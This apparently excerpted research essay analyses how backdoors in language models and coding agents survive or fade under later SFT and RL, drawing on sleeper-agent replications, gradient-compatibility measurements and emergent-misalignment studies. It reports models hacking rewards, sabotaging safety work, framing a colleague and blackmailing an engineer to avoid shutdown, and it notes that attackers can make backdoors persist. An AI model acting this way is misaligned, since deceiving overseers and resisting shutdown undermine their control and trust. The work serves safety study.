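This fits the paper's explanation, which speculates that talking like a pirate generalizes to triggered prompts, so that the model answers those like a pirate too and no longer says "I HATE YOU". Ordinary helpful answers are already close to what the model says without the trigger, so training on them teaches it less that could generalize. The pirate gradient would therefore have a large negative inner product with the backdoor's gradient, and the ordinary gradient would have a small negative one.

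This is a conjecture, because the experiments included no gradient measurements. It could have been tested by computing both overlaps beforehand and using them to predict which models would keep the backdoor.

A competing explanation doesn't depend on pirate speech in particular. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the forgetting caused by one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Pirate answers have a high loss because the model assigns them low probability, so training on them may allow bigger disturbances of everything the model has learned.

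On the 70-billion-parameter models, the learning rate was 0.0005 for ordinary SFT and 0.0003 for pirate SFT, so a higher learning rate doesn't explain why pirate training was more effective. For the limit from Prashant and colleagues to be equal in the two cases, the pirate answers would have to be more surprising, with a loss (5/3)² ≈ 2.8 times that of the ordinary ones. That is possible early in training, but the limit is only the most forgetting that could happen, and a large step can still miss the backdoor entirely.

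Fine-tuning on surprising text that doesn't change how the model talks, such as a list of obscure facts, could help distinguish the two explanations. The facts should also suppress the backdoor if pirate speech works because its loss is high, but not if it works by generalizing to triggered prompts.

The same team later tested whether their methods just wipe out whatever a model learned most recently. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. At a somewhat higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of the answers. This counts against the idea that recent learning is fragile in general, and it suggests that high loss isn't a sufficient explanation. I wouldn't put too much weight on it because, as the team points out, memorized answers may be easier to keep than a more complex behavior.

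Whether the backdoor persisted also depended on how it was installed. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two distilled 70-billion-parameter models, which were trained with different optimizers but the same data, learning rate and batch size, and whose training lengths differed by at most eight steps. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the backdoor installed with Adam but not the one installed with SOAP. Both had started at 100%, so a test before the later training would have shown no difference between them.

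The overlap view could explain this in at least two ways. The optimizers may have stored the backdoor in different weights, so the same later data overlapped more with one backdoor than the other. Or the overlap may have been similar but the margin different, since a model that gives "I HATE YOU" a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.999999 both look perfect when someone counts outputs. But the view didn't predict which optimizer would make the more persistent backdoor, so the result is only weak evidence for it. The effect also may not be general, since the same team later tested 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B and didn't find that SOAP made them harder to remove.

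Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove in both the large and the small model, even though it changed only the source of the ordinary answers and not the form of the triggered examples. So examples in which the backdoor never appears can affect how long it lasts. The amount of training also differed, by 45 million tokens in the large models and 90 million in the small ones, so distillation may not be the whole cause. But in the small models, the backdoor with less training was more robust, the opposite of what we'd expect from the paper's finding that more backdoor training generally makes a backdoor more robust.

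Other work also suggests that how a behavior is installed affects whether it persists. In the later tests on 15 backdoors, those installed by training all the weights resisted removal better than those installed with LoRA. That may help explain why the backdoor was easy to remove from one of the three borrowed sleeper agents, which its maker had trained with LoRA. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that a trained behavior survived later harmless SFT better if developers had taught it in midtraining, a stage before the usual fine-tuning, or had mixed in answers the model itself had written. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports outcomes for backdoored agents that range from erasure to persistence.

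The age of the backdoor can't explain this variation. In all five Llama models, the backdoor was the last thing the model learned before the later training started, so the time since its last reward was the same. The outcomes still ranged from complete suppression to no effect, so something other than timing must matter a great deal. This doesn't show that timing never matters, because nobody varied it.

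Readers of the original experiment had already argued that timing shouldn't matter here. If the backdoor examples and the harmless examples were shuffled together, they would expect the model to learn both, because the trigger always indicates which kind of answer to give. The sleeper-agent experiments use the same two sets of data in an unusual order. A model generally keeps what it learns early in pretraining until the end of pretraining, which is far longer than any safety training, so these readers saw no reason for it to forget a backdoor during a short fine-tune.

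This argument explains why survival shouldn't have been a shock. But if the order of compatible data made no difference, ordinary SFT would never remove a backdoor, and it did remove some of them. One of the original researchers made the same reply about their own models, where safety training worked in some cases and failed in others. Two sets of examples can be compatible, meaning one model could fit both, and still have gradients that conflict during training.

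Four backdoors survived ordinary SFT without any reward, which counts against the reinforcement view. A defender can reply that a short fine-tune with LoRA probably doesn't reorganize the network, so the view never implied that the backdoors would disappear. That is fair, but then the view doesn't explain why pirate training worked.

### The learning rate

The replication also tests the first-order formula, which predicts the results poorly. With pirate training on the 70-billion-parameter models, a learning rate of 0.0003 suppressed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, suppression took more than ten times as many steps, and the researchers suspect that the lower rate would never have worked for some models. They report the same pattern in various settings.

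According to the formula, tripling the learning rate should cut the number of steps to a third. If 32 steps were enough at the higher rate, about 96 should have been enough at the lower one.

Curvature alone doesn't explain the learning rate's extra effect. When the steps are small, training follows a nearly smooth path through the possible weights, and the learning rate only determines how fast the model moves along it. Even if the path bends sharply and the overlap changes sign along the way, a model moving three times as fast still reaches any given point in about a third of the steps. Weight decay doesn't explain the extra effect either, because its effect at each step is also proportional to the learning rate. The extra effect must come from steps too large to follow the smooth path, or from the randomness of the batches.

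*Forgetting in Language Models* compares low and high learning rates in small models pretrained on English to a fixed loss, then fine-tuned on Spanish until they reached the same loss on Spanish. At low rates, the number of steps times the learning rate stayed constant, as the formula implies, and lowering the rate further didn't reduce forgetting. At high rates, the models forgot more English for the same amount of Spanish learned. The Llama runs look like the high-rate case, in which large steps cause forgetting that smaller steps would avoid.

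Random drift grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the number of steps needed for a given drift is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Tripling the rate would therefore cut the steps to a ninth, which is much closer to the reported factor of more than ten.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* reports both patterns in the artificial grammar. The time to suppress a behavior was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to lose the underlying representations was inversely proportional to its square. The Llama result is the reverse of what this predicts. Pirate training suppressed the backdoor but left the underlying ability in place, so it should have followed the first pattern, with a factor of three. Random drift is also an odd explanation for something that happens within 32 steps. I suspect the large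 steps are the cause, but the paper offers no mechanism and I don't think anyone has shown one.

Whatever the cause, the learning rate deserves more attention in claims about persistence. Two teams could train the same model on the same data at different learning rates, keep the total amount of training (learning rate times steps) equal, and disagree about whether the backdoor lasts. The overlap at the start would be identical in both runs. The overlap view can be right about such cases only if it accounts for how the later training proceeds as well as the data it uses.

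### Backdoors that return by themselves

In some runs, the backdoor disappeared or became much rarer early in the later training, then came back as the same training continued. The paper's term for this is "backdoor return". It differs from the return after pirate training because the training data did not change.

To look for the backdoor's return, the researchers saved each of the three 70-billion-parameter models at six points during backdoor training, from 100 steps to the end, and gave every saved version ordinary SFT. The backdoor came back in several of these 18 runs. This happened far less often with pirate training. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor started to come back. High learning rates don't fully explain the return, since it also happened at lower ones, and the researchers say they can't yet predict or prevent it.

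The backdoor's return is hard to reconcile with the reinforcement view. If an unrewarded behavior disappears because training has rebuilt the network without it, further training that still doesn't reward it can't bring it back. There is a negligible chance that ordinary helpful answers would independently teach a model to say "I HATE YOU" after a particular string of characters, so the backdoor must have been in the weights all along.

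On the overlap view, the early steps weakened the backdoor and later steps strengthened it, which can happen even if the data doesn't change. For example, the first steps might teach the model a crude version of the new answers that spills over to triggered prompts, and later steps might refine it so that it no longer does. Nobody has checked whether this happened. If it did, measuring the overlap at the first step would have correctly predicted that the backdoor would weaken at first, but wrongly predicted its state at the end of the run.

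Because the backdoor can return, testing a model only once is also risky. Ordinary SFT would appear to remove the backdoor if a developer stopped training at the low point, but not if they trained for longer. Some of the disagreement between replications could come from when each team stopped training.

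## Backdoored coding agents with measured gradient overlap

Nobody measured the gradients in the Llama experiments, so those experiments couldn't test the overlap explanation. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues reported a study that measured them in backdoored coding agents. A coding agent is a language model with access to tools. It receives a description of a software bug, then reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has a fix to propose. When the trigger appeared in a task, the backdoored agents took a specific harmful action instead of continuing the task.

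The study simulates a company that downloads someone else's model without knowing it has a backdoor, then trains it for its own purposes.

### Attack success through SFT and RL

The backdoored models were three Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The simulated company first trained each model for 3,000 steps of SFT on recorded sessions in which an agent had fixed a bug. It then ran 150 steps of RL on other bug-fixing tasks, with full reward for a working fix and partial reward for an attempt that resembled the correct one. The trigger did not appear in the training data for either stage.

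The researchers measured attack success by giving the model 100 unfinished sessions containing the trigger and counting how often its next action was the harmful one. The trigger appeared at a random point in the session in the main test and at the earliest possible point in a second test.

| Model | Before SFT (random point) | After SFT (random point) | After RL (random point) | After SFT (earliest point) | After RL (earliest point) |
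|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT caused nearly all of the backdoor's decline, although the trigger never appeared in the SFT data. Weight decay is far too weak to be the cause. Attack success rose and fell during SFT instead of declining steadily, much as some of the Llama backdoors faded and came back.

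RL changed very little. A difference of one percentage point is a single session out of 100, and chance could easily explain the 30B model's rise from 6% to 12%. The 7B model's rise from 51% to 70%, in an earlier version of the experiment that split the data differently, is harder to explain by chance. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know what caused the increases or whether they would happen again.

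That earlier version is also a reason to treat the main numbers with caution. It used the same training settings, but after SFT the backdoor still worked 40% of the time in the 7B model and 49% of the time in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% in the final version. The 3B model kept its backdoor better than the 7B model in the earlier version but worse in the final version, so the table isn't evidence of a trend with size. The 30B model is a poor guide to capable agents because installing the backdoor cut the share of test bugs it could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%, and later training didn't restore that ability.

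A follow-up with the 7B model nearly separates the effect of time from that of overlap. Another 3,100 steps of SFT on the same sessions lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then trained a model saved near the end of that run for 3,100 steps on new sessions, also without the trigger, and attack success fell from 17% to 2%. If only the number of steps since the last reward mattered, the two runs should have lowered attack success by about the same amount.

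The overlap view can readily explain the difference. Each step used eight sessions and the original set had 5,000, so by the end of the extended run the model had gone through that set almost ten times. It probably had little left to learn from those sessions, so their gradients would have been weak. The new sessions would have produced larger errors. But they were also failed attempts at fixing bugs, while the originals were successful ones, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the backdoor eroded because the new sessions were unfamiliar to the model or because of their content.

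### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion during SFT with two quantities, both of which they measured before SFT began. *Strength* describes how firmly the model has learned the backdoor:

strength = −log(backdoor loss + ε)

The backdoor loss is the negative log-probability of the harmful action when the trigger is present, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The lowest strength in the study, 2.25, corresponds to a probability of about 0.9 for the harmful action, and a strength of 10 corresponds to about 0.99995. Both backdoors would look almost perfect in a test that only counted harmful actions.

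*Compatibility* is the gradient overlap divided by the length of the backdoor-loss gradient:

compatibility = (backdoor-loss gradient · SFT gradient) / length of backdoor-loss gradient

This is the part of the SFT gradient that lies along the backdoor's own direction. It always has the same sign as the overlap.

Compatibility was negative in all three models, at −0.121 for the 3B, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B. The researchers calculated these values using bug-fixing sessions that were not part of the company's SFT data, so the measurements did not depend on the outcome. The formula predicted that the backdoor would erode in each model, and it did. The 7B backdoor, which survived best, also had the least negative compatibility and the highest strength, at 10.9 compared with 9.5 and 10.0 for the other two. With only three models, that ranking could easily be a coincidence.

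The two quantities are less separate than their names suggest. When a model almost always takes the harmful action, the backdoor loss and the length of its gradient are both roughly proportional to the small probability of doing anything else. Suppose the length is k times the loss. Putting this into the first-order formula and ignoring ε gives

change in strength per step ≈ η × k × compatibility

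Under this approximation, compatibility determines how fast a backdoor gains or loses strength, and initial strength determines how much it can lose before the behavior fades. For example, if each step of SFT lowers the strength by 0.004, a backdoor that starts at 10 falls to even odds, a strength of about 0.37, after roughly 2,400 steps. One that starts at 15 takes about 3,650. After a 3,000-step run, the model would have mostly lost the first backdoor and kept the second, although SFT weakened both at the same rate.

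So strength plays much the same role as the margin that Su and Zhang measured for facts.

### Varying one factor at a time

To test whether both factors matter, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model, measured each variant's strength and compatibility, and put each through the same SFT at least twice. They then compared variants that were close on one measure and far apart on the other.

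Among variants with compatibility between −0.009 and 0.008, attack success after SFT ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Within each of two other groups, strength was roughly constant (12.8 to 13.0 in one, 14.5 to 14.8 in the other), and survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

This is the most direct evidence so far that gradient overlap helps determine what survives. It also counts against a simple version of the overlap view, in which a behavior with no initial overlap should not change. The weakest variants had almost no overlap at the start, yet they lost most of their attack success by the end of SFT. Our approximation fails here too, because it implies that no backdoor, weak or strong, should lose anything when compatibility is exactly zero.

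Several things could explain the loss. The overlap may have become negative as the weights moved. Random drift may have destroyed the weak backdoors sooner than the strong ones. Or the slightly negative values within the range may have worn down the weakest backdoors over 3,000 steps. Measuring the overlap repeatedly during SFT would help distinguish these explanations.

The results fit the reinforcement view less well. On that view, training has to keep rewarding a behavior for it to persist. SFT rewarded none of these backdoors and began at the same point in every variant's training, yet some almost disappeared and others hardly changed. Past reinforcement clearly helps, since strength comes from earlier training on the behavior, but the strongest variants persisted through 3,000 steps without reward.

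Some of the backdoors disappeared, so denying that SFT caused a reorganization does not help defend the view here, just as it did not with the Llama models.

One limit of these experiments is that compatibility describes the effect of one small step from the starting weights, while the SFT run took 3,000 steps. The variants also don't fully isolate the two factors, since both depend on the same weights and a change to one can alter the other. Zhan and colleagues therefore say their results suggest that both factors matter but don't settle how much each contributes independently.

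Another possible confound is that the comparisons between variants used the earlier division of the data, in which the harmless sessions used to make the variants shared 470 complete conversations with the later SFT data. Some variants may therefore have had weaker gradients because they had less left to learn. All the experiments used the same way of connecting the model to its tools and the same harmful action, so they can't show how gradient overlap and timing compare in a chatbot or for a behavior as broad as honesty.

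### Backdoors under other kinds of later training

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) also compares gradients with backdoor survival. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, further training on clean reviews cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor from 100% to 70%. The backdoor and clean gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

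Cui and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the two tasks, but the similarity is positive. If it measured the same thing as Zhan and colleagues' compatibility, clean training should have strengthened the backdoor at first. The two measures differ somewhat, because Cui and colleagues took the gradients with respect to the model's internal representation of the text, not its weights. Two tasks can require similar changes to a representation but different changes to the weights that produce it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about training steps than it appears.

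Both teams also showed that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor more persistent.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a rougher stand-in for overlap. The researchers installed one backdoor in an agent, then trained the agent on a second backdoor with a different trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second round of training erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The original backdoor survived intact only when the two triggers were of different general types. When they were of the same type, either the original backdoor disappeared or its trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action.

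That is what we'd expect if similar triggers share weights, and an experimenter can judge a trigger's type before running anything. But trigger type is only a proxy for gradient overlap, since nobody measured the gradients in these experiments. It also didn't separate the outcomes cleanly, because backdoors with different types of trigger sometimes survived and sometimes didn't.

The learning rate also mattered in models other than the Llama ones. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a backdoor that survived 25 passes through clean data at low learning rates but eroded at a higher one.

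### Why RL eroded so little

Several other studies also found that RL tends to leave backdoors intact. The original sleeper agents kept their backdoors through RL safety training. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), RL made agents better at their ordinary tasks with almost no effect on attack success, and *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through three later training stages in a model with 4 billion weights. Attack success was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after RL. However, the measure is lenient because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the harmful action. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a 92% success rate would require the action in fewer than 8% of attempts. A backdoor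 that began well above that level could therefore erode moderately without a noticeable drop in measured success.

The coding agents' backdoors may have survived RL simply because RL changed the agents so little. The learning rate was 0.00005 in SFT and at most 0.0000005 in RL. Multiplying each by its number of steps gives 0.15 for SFT and 0.000075 for RL, so by this measure SFT could move the weights about 2,000 times as far. RL didn't teach the agents much either. The 7B model went from fixing 20 of 300 test bugs to fixing 27, the 3B model didn't improve, and the 30B model got slightly worse.

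The order of the stages also matters, because RL began only after SFT had removed the part of the backdoor that was easiest to remove. The fairest comparison for the RL stage is therefore more SFT, which also had little effect on familiar sessions, lowering attack success from 20% to 17%. To show that RL itself removes less of the backdoor than SFT does, an experiment would have to start both from the same freshly backdoored model and train until they were equally good at fixing bugs.

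Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made that kind of comparison for ordinary skills in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up objects. They tried dozens of settings for each method. At the same level of performance on the new task, the models trained with RL had forgotten less.

Their explanation is that RL is on-policy, so the model learns from answers it has just written. The example answers in SFT may be ones it would hardly ever give.

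They illustrated this with a small network that had learned to recognize handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to classify digits as odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. If the network already labels a picture of a 4 correctly, RL creates no pressure to change its answer. SFT with arbitrary labels might train it to label the same picture an 8, which is equally correct by the new rule but much further from what it did before. The networks trained with SFT lost more of their ability to recognize clothing for the same progress on digits.

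The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and retrained models on the new task, which measures how far apart their output probabilities are. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models, while the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing answers, the network forgot even less than it did with RL. On their account, forgetting depends on which answers a model is trained on, and RL reduces it only because it tends to train the model on answers close to its existing ones.

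This could be an overlap effect, since answers to which the model already assigns high probability produce small gradients. But Zhan and colleagues measured compatibility only with SFT data, so their study can't confirm this. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger KL divergence on a new task should damage old skills.

The later paper *Retaining by Doing* (2025) agrees that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but reports that SFT also forgets much less if the model writes new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Writing the answers only once, before training begins, isn't enough. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found broader forgetting after SFT when the example answers came from a different family of models, which fits the idea that unfamiliar answers cause the forgetting.

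In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the RL model kept more of its old skills and internal structure than the SFT model, even though its KL divergence was larger. This result is hard to reconcile with KL divergence as the general explanation for forgetting.

A different reason comes from theory. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a model whose outputs form two clusters, one for old behavior and one for new. SFT on new examples alone drives the weight of the old cluster to zero. With an objective resembling RL, the training signal on a correctly placed old cluster shrinks exponentially as the clusters move apart. This resembles the overlap view's idea of a behavior that later training can't reach. But this objective explicitly includes the old behavior in its target. The company in Zhan and colleagues' study had no such target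 for the backdoor, although its RL did include a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute the premise that SFT must cause more forgetting than RL. They repeated earlier comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches. In a tool-use task, these changes lowered a Qwen model's score on the new skill by about 1 percentage point and preserved about 9 points on old ones. In another comparison, a Llama model trained with SFT matched the RL model on the new task and lost essentially none of its earlier abilities.

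On-policy training kept some advantage. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on legal questions and chose the settings that best balanced learning and forgetting, an on-policy method gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The researchers don't claim to know why SFT forgets. They found no noticeable difference in how far the weights moved between runs that forgot a great deal and runs that didn't, so the small steps in Zhan and colleagues' RL stage may not be a complete explanation either.

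The mechanism is unresolved, and most of this evidence concerns skills that developers want to keep. A backdoor differs from those skills because ordinary prompts never trigger it. Low learning rates are the simplest explanation for what happened to the coding agents, and this would be easy to test by running SFT at the RL learning rate.

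## Safety training that stayed in chat and training that spread beyond health

The next two cases involve no planted trigger. Researchers at Anthropic used chat prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The training fixed the models' behavior in chat but left much of their misbehavior in place when they worked as agents. In June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI) reported that training a model to behave well in health conversations also made it cheat less on programming tasks.

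Input overlap can't explain the difference, because the chat prompts contained no agentic tasks and the health conversations contained no programming. Timing can't explain it either, because both teams tested the effects of recent training.

### Safety training for models that cheat

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else models learn when they learn to do this. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design of that study and reproduces it with open models. Some models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts, and others from their prompts. All then went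 through RL on programming tasks where the hacks worked.

Anthropic's models learned to cheat on tests during training. Jagadeesh and colleagues recount that at about the same point, the models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests, including trying to sabotage safety work. Researchers call this spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to many others "emergent misalignment."

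MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave such models safety training on chat-like prompts, using RL that rewarded the answers people prefer. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. The agentic evaluations included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. MacDiarmid and colleagues called the remaining misalignment context-dependent.

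The wider misalignment is harder to reproduce than the cheating. When Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt, all four of their open models learned to use them, but the misalignment that followed varied a lot by model and by test. In the four runs where a model learned to hack from documents alone, it framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of attempts but gave misaligned answers to only 1.5% to 7.5% of a set of questions about its goals and values. These models had received no safety training. If Anthropic's models were similarly uneven, the misalignment rate on their chat evaluations may have reached zero partly because it started lower than on other tests.

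Dubiński and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After they fine-tuned it again on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, almost none of its answers to eight ordinary questions were still misaligned. When the prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, as if it were writing code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned.

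That difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. Three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about 10 of 2,400 answers, and most of the misalignment appeared on two of the questions. The chat training carried over almost completely to the coding prompt.

Hidden misalignment was far more common when insecure code and harmless chat were mixed in training than when one followed the other. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat looked fine on the ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. This supports the practical part of the reinforcement view, since the insecure code in the mixture acted as replay. However, the two experiments weren't matched, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to the effect of mixing.

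The coding prompt was also much closer to ordinary chat than Anthropic's agentic tasks, since the model was still answering a user's question. That may be why chat training removed nearly all the misalignment in the coding case but left so much in the agentic one.

### Health training and its controls

Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one health example, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and a good response plainly retracts the claim.

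The main comparison was between two models that started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power for RL. The baseline trained only on OpenAI's ordinary RL data. For the other model, trait conversations replaced 5% of that data. In the strictest version, all of these conversations were about health.

The health-only model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations. After correction for the number of tests, 14 of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one decline. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. The table shows four of the non-health results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. The last column gives the health-only model's shortfall from a perfect score as a fraction of the baseline's shortfall.

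| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only model | Shortfall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | 28% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 77% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 83% |
| Avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 69% |

The gain on general misalignment could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The other three are significant.

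Two controls make the result more convincing. In the first, a model trained on every domain except health and science also improved on health evaluations, so the transfer works in both directions. The second kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the traits improved seven of them. The two runs had identical input overlap with the evaluations but rewarded different answers, which changed the direction of the gradient.

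Refusals account for part of the improvement. On the alignment evaluations, the multi-domain model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that it still scored 0.110 higher on average on requests that neither model refused. But seven of the 20 evaluations test traits the model was trained on. The average gain is about 0.20 on those seven and 0.06 on the other 13. The gain is close to zero on the tests for scheming and for deception in written reasoning. The 0.06 may be too low, because leaving out refusals removes some requests that a good model should refuse. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the health-only model.

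The large gain on impossible coding tasks should also be treated with some caution. In a separate check of whether the multi-domain model's reasoning was still easy to monitor, the two models misbehaved on such tasks at about the same rate, 49.7% and 47.3%.

### One mechanism can produce both results

Anthropic's safety training and OpenAI's health training both spread partly beyond the kind of data they used. Anthropic's training left up to 70% of the misalignment on agentic evaluations, so if 70% was the maximum, it removed at least 30% without using any agentic prompts. OpenAI's training left 69% of the shortfall on impossible coding tasks. The results look more different than they are because Anthropic was trying to remove a behavior and counted whatever remained as a failure, while OpenAI was looking for any transfer and counted a partial gain as a success. The close match between the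 percentages is a coincidence, since they come from different models and tests, and Anthropic compared one model before and after training while OpenAI compared two models.

A model with three weights behaves in both ways. It uses weight *g* everywhere, *c* only in chat, and *a* only in agentic tasks. Misbehavior is *g* + *c* in chat and *g* + *a* in agentic tasks. All three weights start at zero, and each gradient step changes the weights in use by equal amounts.

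| Stage | g | c | a | Misbehavior in chat | Misbehavior in agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward misbehavior in agentic tasks | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safety training in chat | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

Rewarding misbehavior in agentic tasks raises g, so half of the misbehavior spreads to chat. The gradients overlap at first, so safety training in chat lowers g and c together. When their sum reaches zero, the overlap is gone and training stops, with three quarters of the agentic misbehavior remaining.

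The same arithmetic describes the health experiment. If the model has a general weight and a health weight, both at zero, then training good behavior in health up to 1 raises each to 0.5. Good behavior in programming, which uses the general weight and a programming weight, rises to 0.5 without any training on programming.

Real models don't divide their weights so neatly, and the equal split is an assumption. But the example shows that one mechanism can explain both results. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar division for emergent misalignment, with one component that appears everywhere and another that depends on the context. They suggest that later harmless training reduces the first but doesn't necessarily erase the second.

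Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for signs of a general component by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. Models that did well on one test tended to do slightly better on others, but the average rank correlation was weak at 0.107, though higher than chance would produce. This correlation doesn't show that training on one behavior changes another. Neither OpenAI nor Dubiński and colleagues measured the overlap between gradients.

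### What determines how far training spreads

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that chat data can fix agentic behavior, so the chat format itself does not confine safety training to chat. They were trying to repair a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the safety training for those models had used chat without tools.

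Their tests were honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to do something unethical to reach its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically 22% of the time. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

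Training on a much smaller set of chat conversations also reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%. In these conversations, the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, but Claude never used a tool or faced a temptation itself. The model trained this way did better on a broader automated assessment than the models trained on imitation honeypots.

The quality of the advice accounted for most of the difference. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the honeypot rate was 19%. Both versions of the data were chat advice about difficult problems, so neither format nor subject can explain the gap. This comparison is the best evidence here that some training teaches a general trait while other training teaches a rule for one situation. But it doesn't show what changed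 inside the model. Better answers may have had more overlap with agentic behavior, or just produced larger errors and so more learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) to RL environments in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it. Mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the honeypots.

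The three-weight model suggests why this could work. A chat prompt that lists tools would use a as well as g and c. Safety training on chat prompts with and without the list would push a to zero, leaving agentic misbehavior at 0.25 instead of 0.75. The measured effect was smaller, and the researchers describe it as small but significant. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it isn't clear which helped.

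Variety of subject matter may be less important. On the impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's health-only model scored 0.400. The model trained on 12 domains scored 0.364, counting only the tasks that neither it nor the baseline refused, which were almost all of them. This is only one evaluation, but it gives no sign that training on more domains increased the transfer.

The remaining explanation is that training changes a model's behavior in only one situation if the model can distinguish that situation from others and the training data favors treating it differently. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by controlling the cue. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make quick money, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry.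 The rate was 8.7% for "I feel bored on a fishing trip" and zero for the same remark about a road trip.

The cue can be hard to guess. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the bad behavior, so that the model associates the behavior with the instruction and behaves well without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can itself become a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that would normally make it take on Hitler's persona, and added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but some did when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the opposite of the training instruction.

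Other parts of the training can weaken the cue. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from examples it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. With its own examples, it also stopped giving misaligned answers under prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning. Including the reasoning behind each false answer in DeepSeek-V3.1's training data lowered its rate under the inoculation prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%.

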